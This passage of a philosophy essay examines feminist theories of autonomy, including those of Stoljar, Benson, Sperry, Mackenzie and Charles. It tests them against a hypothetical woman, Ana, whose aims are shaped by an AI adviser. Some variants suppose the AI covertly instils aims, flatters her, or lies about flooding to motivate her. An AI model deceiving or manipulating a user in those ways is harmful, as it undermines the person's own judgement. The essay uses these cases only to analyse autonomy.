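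The third condition is the absence of *inhibiting factors*. Nobody had drugged or hypnotised the women, and if Luker was right about how they weighed advantages and disadvantages, their upbringing had not stopped them from thinking. A procedural theorist may object that the upbringing was an inhibiting factor. But everyone has an upbringing, so she has to say why this one counts as inhibiting when one that teaches girls to value independence does not. She can't say that it taught something demeaning, because that would be a judgement about content. She could say that it discouraged questions, but then a woman whose family had let her question everything, and who accepted the norm anyway, would still meet the condition.

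A woman who thinks of fertility as something to prove to a future husband easily meets the *endorsement* condition, since she will approve of wanting to prove it. *Coherence* is the condition of the five that the women least clearly meet. They did not want to be pregnant, and any who thought premarital sex wrong while having it were acting against their own standards. Some of this conflict is only apparent, because people can choose a risk without choosing the bad outcome, just as someone who drives without insurance doesn't want an accident. But a woman who does what she believes to be wrong really is divided, and a theorist such as Harry Frankfurt, who requires wholeheartedness, could deny that she is autonomous. Stoljar's argument therefore requires that at least a few of the women were not divided in this way, which is reasonable to suppose.

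### What Stoljar thought the women lacked

According to Stoljar, the problem was in the norms the women reasoned from. Women who had internalized the false norm that having children makes a woman worthier did not, she wrote, "have the capacity to perceive it as false". They could use the norm to work out what to do, but could not assess it. They therefore lacked normative competence, which on Lee's reading of Stoljar requires true beliefs and the ability to reflect critically on one's decisions.

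A person can have that ability without having the true beliefs. If competence requires a true belief about the norm, anyone who accepts a false norm lacks it, however capable she is of questioning the norm. If competence is only a capacity, Stoljar has to show that the women *could not* have recognized that the norm was false, and interviews are poor evidence for that because they record what the women believed at the time. If one of them had joined a women's group the following year and changed her mind within a month, it would be natural to say that she had been able to recognize the norm as false all along.

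Stoljar could reply that the group gave the woman a capacity she did not have before, as a language course gives someone the capacity to read Greek. This may be true of some women, especially if nobody they knew had ever doubted the norm. It is less plausible for women who had already heard the norm challenged and had not been persuaded. In 2014 Stoljar conceded Benson's point that her original chapter had conflated theories that restrict the content of preferences with theories that require competence.

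### Benson's student

Benson defended a theory of normative competence before Stoljar did, and in 1991 he gave an example that later writers often use. An eighteen-year-old college student does excellent work, has many friends and leads an active life. Yet she often feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. Benson used such cases against Christman. The student has absorbed the standards of beauty so deeply that it is hard to believe she would have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquiring them.

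Benson's early theory, as the feminist entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, requires a person to be aware of the standards that apply to her conduct, appreciate them and use them to evaluate what she might do. A person who is competent in this sense can still choose badly.

It is hard to say which standards apply. Susan Wolf, who has a similar theory, appeals to objective moral reasons. Benson appealed instead to the standpoints of people and institutions that a person actually has ties to, such as her friends, family and workplace. But the student may be highly competent by those standards, because she knows exactly how people expect her to look and judges herself accordingly. To say that she lacks competence, we would have to judge her from another standpoint, and it is unclear where Benson could find one. He saw part of this problem himself, noting that when the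 prevailing norms belittle women, a woman who becomes good at applying them is learning to belittle herself. He suggested that marginalised groups develop alternative norms together, for instance through consciousness-raising.

Stoljar's theory explains this more directly. The student lacks competence because she cannot see that her worth does not depend on her looks, whatever her friends think. The drawback is that we need to know which norms are false before we can say who is autonomous. This is a minor problem for the norm that a woman's worth depends on her looks or fertility, but a greater one for norms about religion or family duty, where thoughtful people disagree and each side could call the other incompetent.

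Benson later revised his theory, partly because he wanted to keep autonomy separate from moral responsibility. An upbringing that keeps someone from recognizing a wrong may be a good reason to blame him less, but he may still be acting on his own values.

### Were the women bargaining?

Elizabeth Sperry objected in 2013 that theories like Stoljar's count oppressed people as non-autonomous without proper investigation. As Lee explains Sperry's argument, Stoljar reads Luker's interviews as showing that a woman risked pregnancy because she believed that a real woman is fertile. Sperry's alternative reading is that she risked it because the men she might marry believed this. In the 1960s women had strong economic and social reasons to marry, and a woman could take account of men's values without sharing them.

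Other interviewees fit neither reading. Sperry thought some sounded like people who enjoy taking risks. One had stopped using contraception because being responsible for it spoiled her enjoyment of sex. It is hard to see her as governed by a norm that women shouldn't enjoy sex, and Sperry interpreted her decision as a protest.

Sperry's objection does not defeat Stoljar's argument, because one woman who had internalized the norm and met the procedural conditions would be enough for a counterexample, and Sperry seems to accept that there were some. But the objection does weaken the case, because part of the appeal of Luker's study was that it offered real women instead of a philosopher's stipulations. If we can't tell from the interviews which women believed the norm and which were dealing with men who did, we have to stipulate the answer, and Luker's subjects become as artificial as the Deferential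 Wife.

Sperry's reading also separates the intuition from the diagnosis. The shrewd bargainer sees that the norm is false, so she has normative competence. Yet oppressive norms influenced her choice, because they set the terms on which she could marry. Anyone who thinks that she too falls short of autonomy needs an explanation other than her beliefs.

### The macho man

Lee's own objection is that Stoljar's theory counts too many people as non-autonomous. Lee's example, borrowed from Diana Meyers, is the "unregenerate macho male". His culture expects him to dominate his wife, in some cases by beating her, and he respects himself for doing so. He has internalized a false norm about men and women and is blind to his own cruelty. By Stoljar's standard he lacks normative competence, so he is as non-autonomous as the woman who thinks she must prove her fertility, which Lee finds implausible.

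In her view, the two differ in social standing. If a woman insists on using contraception, people may take it as proof that she sleeps around, which damages her prospects of marriage. If a man stops hitting his wife, he may have to put up with friends who think him soft. He loses less by giving up his norm than she does by giving up hers, and society lets him do more as long as he keeps it. Lee concludes that he is more autonomous than she is and that we should hold him liable for what he does.

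Stoljar could accept most of this and keep her diagnosis, because normative competence bears on local autonomy, whereas Lee is mainly describing global autonomy. The man and the woman could be equally unable to assess their norms even if he has far more control over his life than she does over hers. Meyers herself does not share Lee's starting point, since she says that the man did not adopt his role autonomously. Lee also allows that we could hold the man liable whether or not he is autonomous, although she thinks this would neglect his social position.

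Still, her example shows that Stoljar's explanation covers more cases than the intuition does. The intuition is about women who live by norms of *femininity*, but anyone can be unable to see that a norm is false. If readers accept the verdict on Luker's subjects but hesitate over the macho man, their hesitation suggests that they were responding to something besides false belief in the first case. It may have been the harm the norm does to the woman who holds it, or how few alternatives she had.

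### Stoljar's account in 2014

In a later chapter, Stoljar approaches the subject through *adaptive preferences*, which people form to fit bad or narrow circumstances, often without noticing. In Jon Elster's standard example, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides he doesn't want them. A girl in a patriarchal household may likewise come to prefer housework because her family would never allow her anything else.

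Christman's test of non-alienation favours the girl's preference. Wanting a career she couldn't have frustrated her, but once she gives up that wish, she is content with the life that is left. Stoljar allows that Gerald Dworkin's condition of procedural independence might do better, since indoctrination and coercion often shape what oppressed people want. This is a change from 2000, when she held that Luker's subjects passed the procedural tests. But she argues that applying the condition requires moral judgments about how much education a girl is owed, or when pressure makes a choice forced rather than merely hard, because facts about psychology won't settle either question.

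A content-neutral theorist can reasonably reply that girls are entitled to schooling and to hear about other ways of living, without taking a view on what they should want afterwards. This entitlement is a moral claim, so she gives up neutrality about upbringing but keeps it about aims. Stoljar's argument therefore works better against someone who claims to use no values at all than against someone who only declines to judge what people want.

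Stoljar also considers the options a person has. She discusses Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with a husband who beat her and regarded the abuse as part of women's lot. People often sensibly adjust their hopes to what is possible, and a short person who gives up on professional basketball hasn't lost any autonomy. Nussbaum thinks Vasanti's case is different because she has given up something she has a right to. Stoljar connects this with Joseph Raz's requirement that an autonomous person have adequate options. Raz imagines a woman alone on an island with a wild animal that hunts her. However well she makes decisions, they are all about how to avoid being eaten.

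Options can be inadequate in rich countries too. Stoljar takes an example from Ann Cudd, who considers couples in a labour market that pays women less. When such a couple has a child, the family is better off if the mother, rather than the father, stays at home. Her decision is rational, but when many mothers make it, employers and everyone else come to expect it, and women's opportunities get worse.

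This approach helps with the shrewd bargainers. Stoljar does not discuss Sperry in the chapter, but she answers Narayan and Harriet Baber, who make similar arguments. Baber suggests that Vasanti reasonably preferred a home with abuse to the street without it. Stoljar replies that weighing costs and benefits well shows that someone is rational, but autonomy requires more than rationality. The same reply could apply to the woman who risks pregnancy to satisfy a suitor. Her beliefs may all be true, but if marriage is her only route to security and men set its terms, she may lack adequate options. This also seems closer to Luker's own conclusions. According to UC Press's summary of *Taking Chances*, risk-taking reflects cultural beliefs and institutional practices rather than some peculiarity of the individual. The macho man is also easier to classify, because he has plenty of acceptable options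 and declines them.

Options do not explain everything, however. Stoljar cites a magazine report on a small American town where a factory had closed and many well-paid men had lost their jobs. In several families the wife became the main earner, yet the couple still treated the husband as the head of the household. A few families in a magazine report are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a preference can outlast the circumstances that produced it. Here the couple's beliefs seem to matter more than their options. Stoljar still thinks that explaining such cases takes a substantive theory, but she no longer thinks the theory has to restrict the content of preferences.

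The change of emphasis also makes Stoljar less vulnerable to an objection to the whole approach. In a paper that PhilArchive lists as citing *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition*, Nicole Dular and Madeline Ward criticise philosophers for inferring that oppressed people are deficient merely because internalized oppression exists. They argue that this inference harms oppressed people, for instance by undermining their self-trust. Stoljar had already agreed in 2014 that labels such as "deformed" desires are misleading and better avoided. She also distinguished autonomy from agency. Someone whose choice isn't autonomous can still plan, weigh alternatives and control herself, and when her options are what make the choice non-autonomous, the theory doesn't imply any defect in her mind.

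### What the intuition leaves open

Ana's household aim falls under the intuition whether the AI proposes it openly or instils it covertly, because a norm about a woman's place motivates her in both versions. But neither of Stoljar's explanations fits the open version well. Ana doesn't lack options, since she has an income, plans of her own and a list of alternatives. She does believe something false about women, but she came to believe it at 45, within a year, after hearing reasons for it. Nothing in the case suggests that she couldn't recognise it as false if someone argued against it. She lacks competence if competence requires true beliefs, but may have it if it requires only the capacity for them. Anyone still certain that the aim is not hers needs either the standard that requires true beliefs or another explanation.

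The intuition leaves the wetland case open, because it implies only that oppressive influence defeats autonomy, not that every preference free of such influence is autonomous. A hypnotist who gave a woman a passion for birdwatching would not be using any norm of femininity, so the intuition would not settle whether the passion was her own.

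## What changes if autonomy also requires self-respect or self-trust?

Natalie Stoljar traced the problem to the norms that oppressed women reason from. Weak substantive theorists look instead at how oppression affects a woman's opinion of herself. Someone who hears often enough that her judgement is worthless may come to believe it, even if she reasons as well as she ever did. These theorists add self-respect or self-trust to the procedural conditions, so they can describe this harm to autonomy without ruling out any way of life.

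### Which attitude a person needs

Trudy Govier argued in 1993 that people need *self-trust* to do the critical reflecting that procedural theorists ask of them. A woman who thinks a question through has to rely on her answer, which she can't do if she assumes that her answers are no good. Govier therefore requires a sense of one's own basic competence and worth that can survive criticism, and she includes self-respect and self-esteem in it. She drew on the experiences of victims of rape and incest, who tended afterwards to blame themselves and to think less of their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a procedural theorist could apparently accept this, since self-trust matters here because reflection depends on it. The condition hardly restricts the content of a person's choices, because she can trust her judgement and use it to choose almost anything.

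Carolyn McLeod goes further by requiring justified self-trust, where self-trust is optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity. A woman who overrates her competence in some matter lacks justified self-trust there, however confident she feels. McLeod takes her examples from medicine. In one, a woman who miscarried at six weeks couldn't make sense of her turmoil, partly because people tend not to regard such a loss as something to grieve over. She came to doubt her feelings after hearing remarks such as "it was a blessing in disguise", which gave them no support. McLeod also thinks that when we act autonomously, we try to meet moral responsibilities to ourselves. This indirectly restricts the content of autonomous aims. She bans no particular aim, but a woman would find it hard to treat herself well while pursuing a plan of letting others mistreat her.

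Paul Benson argued in 1994 that autonomy requires a sense of being worthy to act. A person must regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct, given the demands she thinks others could appropriately make of her. She doesn't have to answer well, and nobody has to be asking. Benson (2005), *Feminist Intuitions and the Normative Substance of Autonomy*, addresses the dispute between feminists who think that only a value-laden theory can explain the damage done by oppressive upbringings and feminists who find such theories too restrictive. His later work keeps the theory partly value-laden by requiring people to treat themselves as fit and worthy to speak for what they do. But this restricts the content of a person's values very little, because she decides which demands are appropriate and may hold herself answerable to a church, a regiment or the fashion industry.

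In 2008 Catriona Mackenzie described self-government as having *normative authority* over one's decisions. A person has this authority if she regards herself as a legitimate source of it, able and entitled to speak for herself. Mackenzie added that people can keep up this attitude only where others recognise them. Her account rules out no particular aim, but some reasons for an aim are hard to combine with the attitude. A nun who vows obedience can think that her decisions were hers to give away, but it is harder for a wife to think this if she obeys because she believes that wives have no right to decide anything.

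Andrea Westlund argues that an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable to outside criticism for the commitments that guide her actions. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept subordination. One responds to other people's criticisms, although they don't convince her, while the other isn't prepared to, and Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. She calls the condition formal, meaning content-neutral, because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular way of justifying herself. Benson doubts this, arguing that holding oneself answerable in a real situation always means applying some normative expectation to oneself. He seems right about that, but the expectation can differ from person to person, so the condition may still be neutral between their aims.

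### The physician's wife

Benson's main example is an excitable, imaginative and passionate woman who is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, takes her temperament for a psychological disorder and treats her as if she were crazy. She becomes helpless and disoriented, and stops thinking of herself as someone whose decisions are worth anything. Benson denies that she is autonomous, although her ability to reason is intact.

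She would pass John Christman's 1991 test. She can see how she comes to believe that she is unstable, and she doesn't resist, because the belief rests on reasons that the scientific establishment of her day accepts and that she has no cause to doubt. Nobody has drugged or threatened her, and her beliefs are consistent. She has had the outbursts, and a doctor who knows her well has made the diagnosis, which is more evidence than most people have when they accept one.

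The case resembles the 1944 film *Gaslight*, in which a husband tricks his wife into thinking she is losing her mind to conceal his search for something valuable hidden in her house. A procedural theorist can easily explain what is wrong in the film, because the wife would reject her belief if she knew about the tricks. Benson's physician doesn't trick his wife; he believes what he tells her and may well be trying to help her. So a person can lose her standing in her own eyes without anyone wishing her harm and without making a mistake in reasoning herself.

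Allen (2008), in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, defends the procedural side by asking what the wife would think if she learned that the diagnosis was wrong. She would surely disown the way she had come to distrust herself, whether or not her husband had meant to mislead her. But people often act on false information without losing any freedom, as when a man takes an umbrella because of a mistaken weather forecast, even if he would have left it at home had he known better. Allen therefore limits the imagined reflection to facts about whether the person's powers of deliberation were working properly. Unlike the forecast, the diagnosis impaired those powers. It damaged what Allen calls *primary self-esteem*, the ability to evaluate one's own abilities, character and conduct, and a person can't deliberate effectively without some self-confidence.

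Benson answered in correspondence that the wife still has her deliberative skills and has only stopped trusting herself to use them. Allen replied that she can no longer use them on anything that matters, such as whom to spend time with, and that this is enough to count as impairment. The two now hardly disagree about her. Allen, the procedural theorist, has kept his verdict by making a form of self-esteem part of competence, which is close to what Govier had proposed. They still disagree about whether autonomy requires a person to feel able to answer to *other people*.

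Allen thinks not, and gives the example of Friedrich, who decides he is a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit. Friedrich could never explain this choice to anybody, but he can measure his conduct against his own ideals, and he resolved long ago to withdraw if the world around him became intolerable. Allen counts him as free. Whether he meets Benson's condition depends on why he can't explain himself. He meets it if he thinks other people have no business judging him by their standards, since the condition covers only demands that he finds appropriate. But if he thinks their demands are fair and he is too worthless to reply, he fails it and looks much like the physician's wife. Allen's example is persuasive mainly when we assume that Friedrich rejects other people's standards.

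The case of the physician's wife is better evidence against purely procedural theories than Luker's interviews were. Stoljar needed her readers to agree that some women's preferences were suspect because of the norms behind them. Benson asks his readers to agree only that something has gone wrong with a woman who no longer thinks her choices count, without judging any of her preferences. In his chapter for Veltman and Piper's collection, he uses the point against Marilyn Friedman, who had worried that theories with demanding conditions make the autonomy of marginalised people invisible. He replies that a theory with too few conditions can make assaults on their autonomy invisible. For example, a woman may act on values she has examined and endorsed while somebody is destroying her sense that she is competent to speak for them.

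### Ana after a year of advice

Like the physician, Ana's adviser means well, has her trust and, in the open versions, gives reasons that she finds convincing. Suppose that during the year it is right about drainage, grants and even which days she will feel discouraged. She might end the year having learned a lot and ready to run a restoration project, or she might have stopped forming an opinion before asking for one. In the second case, if a neighbour asked why the wetland was worth the trouble, she would feel that it wasn't for her to say.

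The table shows how the added conditions apply to four ways the year could affect her, assuming she meets any procedural conditions each theorist also imposes.

| Ana's view of herself | Govier | McLeod | Benson |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts her judgement, and it is good. | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| She relies on the AI about drainage, where it knows more, but thinks the decision is hers. | Passes | Passes | Passes |
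| Praise has led her to overrate her judgement. | Passes, if her confidence can survive criticism | Fails | Passes |
| She thinks her judgement counts for nothing. | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Nothing in the table would change if the aim were her brother's household. The verdict depends on how Ana's opinion of herself changed over the year, which was a side effect of the influence that gave her an aim. An adviser could give her either aim without damaging her self-trust, or ruin her self-trust without giving her any aim.

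This also means the test can't single out the new aim. If Ana thinks her judgement is worthless, her old wish to see more of her sister fails the test along with her wish to restore a wetland, although the adviser had no part in the old one. The theorist can soften this by allowing for self-distrust limited to one subject, as McLeod does when she assesses competence context by context. Ana might distrust herself only about what to do with her life. Even then, all her plans for her life would fail, including any she formed before she lost her job.

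An adviser can be open about its reasons and still damage a person's self-trust. The physician damaged his wife's by telling her exactly what he thought and why. An adviser that fully explains its reasons every day, and is nearly always right, may do more to convince Ana that her own opinion is unnecessary than one that influences her covertly. The covert adviser praises her, and she may finish the year feeling unusually capable.

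Allen's remarks on flattery suggest why that feeling should not entirely reassure us. He describes a supervisor who gets a menial task done by repeatedly telling an insecure employee that nobody else in the department can do it right. At first flattery takes away only the desire to examine oneself closely, but the ability may waste away if it goes unused for long enough. The employee would then have plenty of self-confidence but very little capacity to evaluate himself. On this view, Ana's ability to evaluate herself could be damaged even though she is cheerful, and we would have to find out whether she can still revise her picture of herself when the evidence goes against it. In the constructed case, we know only that the AI praises her steps towards the aim. If the steps are good and the praise is accurate, even McLeod's stricter condition gives no reason to object.

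### Confident people with oppressive aims

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who has fully accepted an oppressive norm will often have the confidence she needs to explain and defend her commitment to others. Stoljar made the point with Benson's own example of a student who worries about her looks. In one sense the student's self-worth is low, but she regards herself as able to answer for her conduct by the fashion industry's standards, which she thinks properly apply to her. She therefore has the kind of self-worth that Benson requires.

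The household versions of Ana's case raise the same difficulty. Whether the aim damages her self-regard depends on what she takes "a woman's place" to mean. If she has accepted that women are poor judges and should leave decisions to men, she has accepted something about her own judgement too, and will probably fail the requirement. Even a woman who argues confidently for this view is in an odd position, because she relies on her own judgement to argue that it is unreliable. But the norm need not concern competence. Like Hill's Deferential Wife, who readily agrees that women are men's intellectual equals, Ana may think highly of her own intelligence and hold that women should devote theirs to a household, in which case she would pass.

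Benson can accept this result, since he rejects the feminist intuition. He argues in his later chapter that taking women's experience seriously includes respecting their sense that they can answer for what they do, even when their upbringing has given them mistaken ideas about how to live. A woman can have good reasons to live by a traditional norm, and some of its best critics once accepted it and came to reject it from within. If accepting it had taken away their autonomy, it would be harder to explain how they were able to criticise it.

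A theorist who wants to deny that the student or the confident Ana is autonomous has to require more than confidence. McLeod's demand for justified self-trust may not rule out the student, because she may be right about her competence. She is a good student and probably does know how to straighten hair, but she is mistaken about what makes a person worth something. We could rule her out by counting self-respect only if it rests on true beliefs about one's worth. But this would bring back Stoljar's requirement that a person be able to see that a norm is false, and with it the problem of saying which norms are false.

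So the objection succeeds against anyone who accepts the feminist intuition and also thinks that procedural conditions together with self-respect are *sufficient* for autonomy. It does not count against the claim that some self-trust is *necessary*, which is the only claim that the example of the physician's wife supports.

Even the weaker claim needs care, because many people who run their own lives doubt themselves. Mackenzie raises this worry in Veltman and Piper's collection, asking in effect whether anyone never doubts that her commitments are worthwhile, and whether such a person would be insufferable rather than autonomous. She answers that the attitudes must be "appropriate" and that people have them in different degrees. She concedes in a note that theorists owe an account of which attitudes are appropriate but doesn't give one there, which is a large omission. If an appropriate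 attitude is one that fits the facts about a person's abilities, the condition is the same as McLeod's. If it is one that fits her equal worth, whether a wife or a sister meets the condition depends heavily on what equality requires of her.

Making self-trust part of autonomy could also harm people a second time. If abuse takes away a woman's self-trust, her family or her doctor may feel entitled to decide for her. Mackenzie denies that this follows. She argues that when others' contempt has weakened someone's confidence, we have reason to change how they treat her and to support her. Benson adds that people can lose a capacity for a while but keep the potential to regain it, sometimes with very modest help, and that this potential already gives others a reason to respect them. Both replies seem right, and they fit the case of the physician's wife, who needs a second opinion more than a guardian.

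### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Mackenzie's chapter in the same collection proposes that philosophers have been arguing at cross-purposes because they treat autonomy as a single thing. She divides it into three dimensions, each of which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Self-determination* is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out important choices about what to value, who to be and what to do. Its conditions are external, such as political liberties and an adequate range of options.
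- *Self-governance* is having the skills to make choices that express or fit one's practical identity, meaning one's sense of who one is and what one is committed to. Its conditions are competence and authenticity.
- *Self-authorization* is regarding oneself as entitled to do both. The person must see herself as answerable for her reasons and must have appropriate self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem, and others must recognise her as having the standing of an autonomous agent.

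The dimensions affect one another. Constant racist and sexist abuse at work, for instance, may wear down an employee's self-regard and so make her worse at deciding things for herself. But a person can also have one dimension without another, and recognizing this resolves some disputes. A political prisoner with firm convictions may govern herself well despite having almost no self-determination, so one philosopher can call her autonomous and another can deny it without either being confused. The physician's wife has her skills and values but has lost her self-authorization, which is a more exact description than calling her unfree.

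The third condition of self-authorization, recognition by others, raises a problem. Mackenzie says that self-respect presupposes such recognition, yet she allows that heroic people keep their self-respect while everyone around them despises them. If these people are fully self-authorizing, then recognition is only a usual cause of the right attitudes and should not be listed as a separate condition. If they are not, then they lack part of their autonomy because of what others think of them, even though they regard themselves exactly as they should.

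Mackenzie used to treat self-authorization as necessary for self-governance, but she now calls that a mistake. The more important consequence is that a woman can apparently have an aim of her own without thinking she is entitled to set it, since authenticity is part of self-governance. Ana's wish to restore the wetland could then be hers even if the year had destroyed her faith in her judgement. She would still have lost something that matters, and might in time lose the aim as well, but losing that faith would not show that the aim was someone else's. On this view, weak substantive theorists have identified a real part of autonomy but are wrong to use it to test whether an aim is a person's own.

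Mackenzie's division of autonomy into dimensions helps much less with the dispute between Friedman and Stoljar. They disagree about whether a preference based on an oppressive norm can be authentic, and the division places that disagreement within self-governance without narrowing it. Mackenzie says that the division doesn't settle how to understand the conditions it includes. But she does take a side, because she favours Christman's test of non-alienation as an account of authenticity. She also suggests that different dimensions, with different thresholds, may matter more in different contexts. Someone who fears that Ana has become too dependent on her adviser should ask about self-authorization. A friend who wants to know whether Ana's aim of serving her brother is really her own is asking about self-governance. If the AI proposed that aim openly and Ana is at ease with how she came to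 want it, Mackenzie's answer will be the same as Christman's.

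## Would a worthwhile aim openly proposed by an AI pass the strong substantive tests?

Procedural and weak substantive theories both allow that Ana could autonomously want to serve her brother's household because that is a woman's place, as long as she has reflected on the aim and respects herself. Strong substantive theories are meant to rule this out. They should still count her aim as autonomous in the case where the AI openly persuades her to restore a wetland, since there is nothing wrong with wanting that. But philosophers have used the label "strong substantive" for at least three different tests. One restricts which aims a person can autonomously have, another restricts the beliefs those aims can be based on, and a third requires the person to be able to tell good norms from bad ones.

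### What Ana wants

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hill considers the Deferential Wife's lack of autonomy a moral failure because she does not treat herself as a moral equal. Anita Superson similarly holds that people who choose subservience make a special kind of moral mistake. Hill's standard is stricter than Paul Benson's. If Ana feels worthy to answer for her conduct but believes her brother's plans should come before hers because he is a man, she meets Benson's standard but not Hill's. Her wetland aim passes both tests, since blocking drainage ditches does not involve ranking herself below other people.

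The encyclopedia also cites Superson among feminists who assume that "deformed" desires, in which oppressed people want what oppresses them, are incompatible with autonomous choice, or at least arise only where autonomy is already damaged. Ana's household aim fails outright under the first claim. Under the second, the aim would be a sign of earlier damage, but it is hard to say what that damage was, because Ana began the year with a character and plans of her own.

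Susan Babbitt argues that people are autonomous in a full or "thick" sense only if their choices are consistent with their objective interests, meaning what is good for them whether or not they think so. She argues that the Deferential Wife's interests lie in an autonomous life rather than a subservient one. Babbitt thinks the wife would still choose deference even if she reasoned well, knew all the facts and vividly pictured the consequences of each choice, because being inferior to men is part of her identity. Her sense of herself would have to change before she could see that an autonomous life is in her interests.

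Ana's household aim is presumably against her interests too, but Babbitt's explanation fits her less well. She had other plans a year ago, so a good argument might bring her back to them. The wetland raises a different difficulty, because an aim can be worthwhile without being good for the person who has it. Restoring the wetland is good for the herons and probably for Ana, who has lost her job and needs something to do. If it meant ten winters in cold water with a bad hip, it would be just as worthwhile but might no longer be in her interests. A strict reading of Babbitt's test would then count the aim against her autonomy. That seems wrong, since people often knowingly sacrifice some of their own interests for a cause.

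Any test of a person's aims also needs a rule for describing them. Keeping house for a brother is not servile in itself. *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory* (Charles 2006) recounts an example that Benson took from Angela Davis, of enslaved women who cared for their own families. Slave owners saw this as what women were expected to do, but for the enslaved it helped their people survive and was an act of resistance. We can't tell whether a woman who does housework is treating herself as an inferior until we know why she does it. A theorist can include the reason in the description, so that Ana's aim becomes "to serve her brother because that is a woman's place". This gives the intended verdict, but the theorist is now judging Ana's beliefs as well as her aim.

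### Why she wants it

Charles argues that Benson's early theory already restricted beliefs. Marilyn Friedman and Diana Meyers had complained that strong substantive theorists rule out certain choices for women. Charles replies that Benson rules out only certain reasons for making a choice, not the choice itself. On Benson's theory, a woman can autonomously shave her legs or wear make-up, but not if she does so because she believes her worth as a person depends on whether men find her attractive.

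This test suits Ana's case well. The household aim fails because of the belief about a woman's place, but the same housework done out of love for a sick brother would pass. The wetland aim passes if the AI's reasons for it are true. By this test, the adviser in the open household version did wrong by giving Ana a demeaning reason.

The test still needs a criterion for what makes a belief objectionable. Benson and Natalie Stoljar emphasise that the beliefs are false. Charles thinks this misses part of the problem, which is that the beliefs subordinate women to men. The norm about a woman's place is objectionable on either account, since it is false and subordinating, but the two accounts can differ on other beliefs.

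### Whether she can tell a good norm from a bad one

Stoljar (2000) requires that a person be able to see that an oppressive norm is false, which concerns her abilities rather than her aim. Ana starts every version with the same education and powers of judgement. A theorist who says that she couldn't tell good norms from bad in the household version, because she accepted the norm about a woman's place, seems committed to an awkward conclusion: she couldn't do so in the wetland version either, and was merely lucky in what her adviser proposed.

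There are two ways to avoid this. Ana's incapacity may be limited to norms about women, which play no part in her decision about the wetland. Or she may have had the capacity in both versions and made a mistake in one, but then the test no longer gives a reason to say that her household aim isn't her own. Unlike the tests of aims and beliefs, a test of capacity separates the two open versions only if we also assume something about what Ana can and can't judge.

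### Why Charles rejects the usual labels

Philosophers disagree about which of these theories are strong substantive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts theories of normative competence in a separate category, whereas Charles uses Benson's as her main example of a strong substantive theory. In *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, Martin (2024) counts Stoljar as a strong substantivist and Benson as a weak one.

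Charles would rename weak substantive theories "procedural plus", because they keep the procedure and add an attitude such as self-trust. She would rename strong substantive theories "nonsubjective", because at least part of their standard comes from outside the person. In her view, procedural theorists really object to this outside standard. John Christman keeps his standard of rationality low because he thinks that if autonomy required well-supported beliefs, it would no longer be self-government. Charles replies that women often endorse the norms that oppress them, so nobody can identify internalized oppression from the woman's point of view alone.

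She illustrates the point with a recipe for chicken and dumplings. A cook who adds arsenic can simmer and strain the dish exactly as usual, but nobody should eat the result. Recognizing what is wrong with the dish requires knowing what arsenic does to people, which a cook can't learn by getting better at simmering. Similarly, people can follow the same steps when they reflect on oppressive norms as when they reflect on harmless ones. This explains why the wetland and the household got the same result on Christman's test when the AI proposed them openly.

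Charles compares beauty norms for women with the norm that a man should have a successful career and support his family. She cites a man laid off by McDonnell Douglas, who told the writer Susan Faludi that he couldn't feel like a man because he couldn't provide for his wife and daughter. Charles argues that the career norm shapes men's reflection and makes them unhappy with themselves, just as beauty norms do for women. Yet she says most feminists regard only the beauty norms as oppressive. She uses the comparison to show that a procedure can't pick out oppression, but it also shows that a norm can interfere with self-government without being oppressive.

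In 2006 Charles concluded that nonsubjective theories were not theories of autonomy, because they valued human flourishing and attended to relations between people, while the tradition of Kant and Mill concerned how individuals make their preferences their own. By 2010 she was willing to call them theories of autonomy. Building on Stoljar, she argued that feminists should adopt a strong substantive theory, and she began to develop one focused on internalized oppression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this later work for the view that a preference to be enslaved or subservient cannot be autonomous. This view restricts what people can autonomously want, a kind of restriction from which she had earlier defended Benson. Under the later theory, Ana's household aim is presumably not her own, since it is a preference for subservience based on an oppressive norm.

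### A false claim about floods

Suppose the AI openly recommends the wetland but tells Ana that it will save the town from flooding. This is false, because the town lies upstream. Ana believes the claim and takes up the project because of it.

Hill and Superson would find nothing servile in Ana's aim, and the wetland is as good for the herons as it was before. Her false belief about floods doesn't affect her ability to assess norms either. The result of the belief test depends on which false beliefs it rules out. If it rules out any false belief, Ana's aim fails along with the household one, but so does that of a man who learns Italian because he wrongly thinks his grandfather came from Naples. If the belief has to be subordinating, as Charles suggests, Ana passes.

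So the more plausible versions of these tests give no grounds for objecting to the false claim, although someone who cares about autonomy may well object to it. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe an employer who lies to an employee that the company will fail unless the employee works unpaid overtime. The employee really does want to keep the company going, but Rubel, Castro and Pham deny that the choice is autonomous, because the employer deliberately deceived the employee. Friedman could object for the same reason, since she requires reflection to be free of deception.

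However, Ana's adviser may have made an honest mistake, or it may have lied because it thought she needed a project. A lie would interfere with her reflection even though the AI meant well. If it was a mistake, she is more like Allen's man who took an umbrella because of a mistaken forecast. Either way, it helps to ask what she would do if she found out the claim was false. If she would stop at once, she wanted to protect the town, and the wetland was only a means. That wish could still be her own even though the project rests on a false claim. If she would carry on because she has come to love the place, the false claim explains why she started but not why she continues.

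### Chess and the difference between necessary and sufficient

Now suppose the AI proposes that Ana master chess. Like most of what people want, this aim is neither demeaning nor especially noble, so a rule against servile aims does not exclude it. If a hypnotist had given Ana her passion for chess, a theory that only prohibited aims with bad content could not explain what had gone wrong.

Catriona Mackenzie and Stoljar had allowed for this in 2000. In a passage that Charles quotes, they define substantive theories as those on which procedural accounts "must be supplemented by some nonneutral condition". On this definition, acceptable content may be necessary for an aim to be autonomous, but it isn't sufficient. The procedural conditions still apply, so a substantive theorist can say that the hypnosis prevents Ana's passion for chess from being her own.

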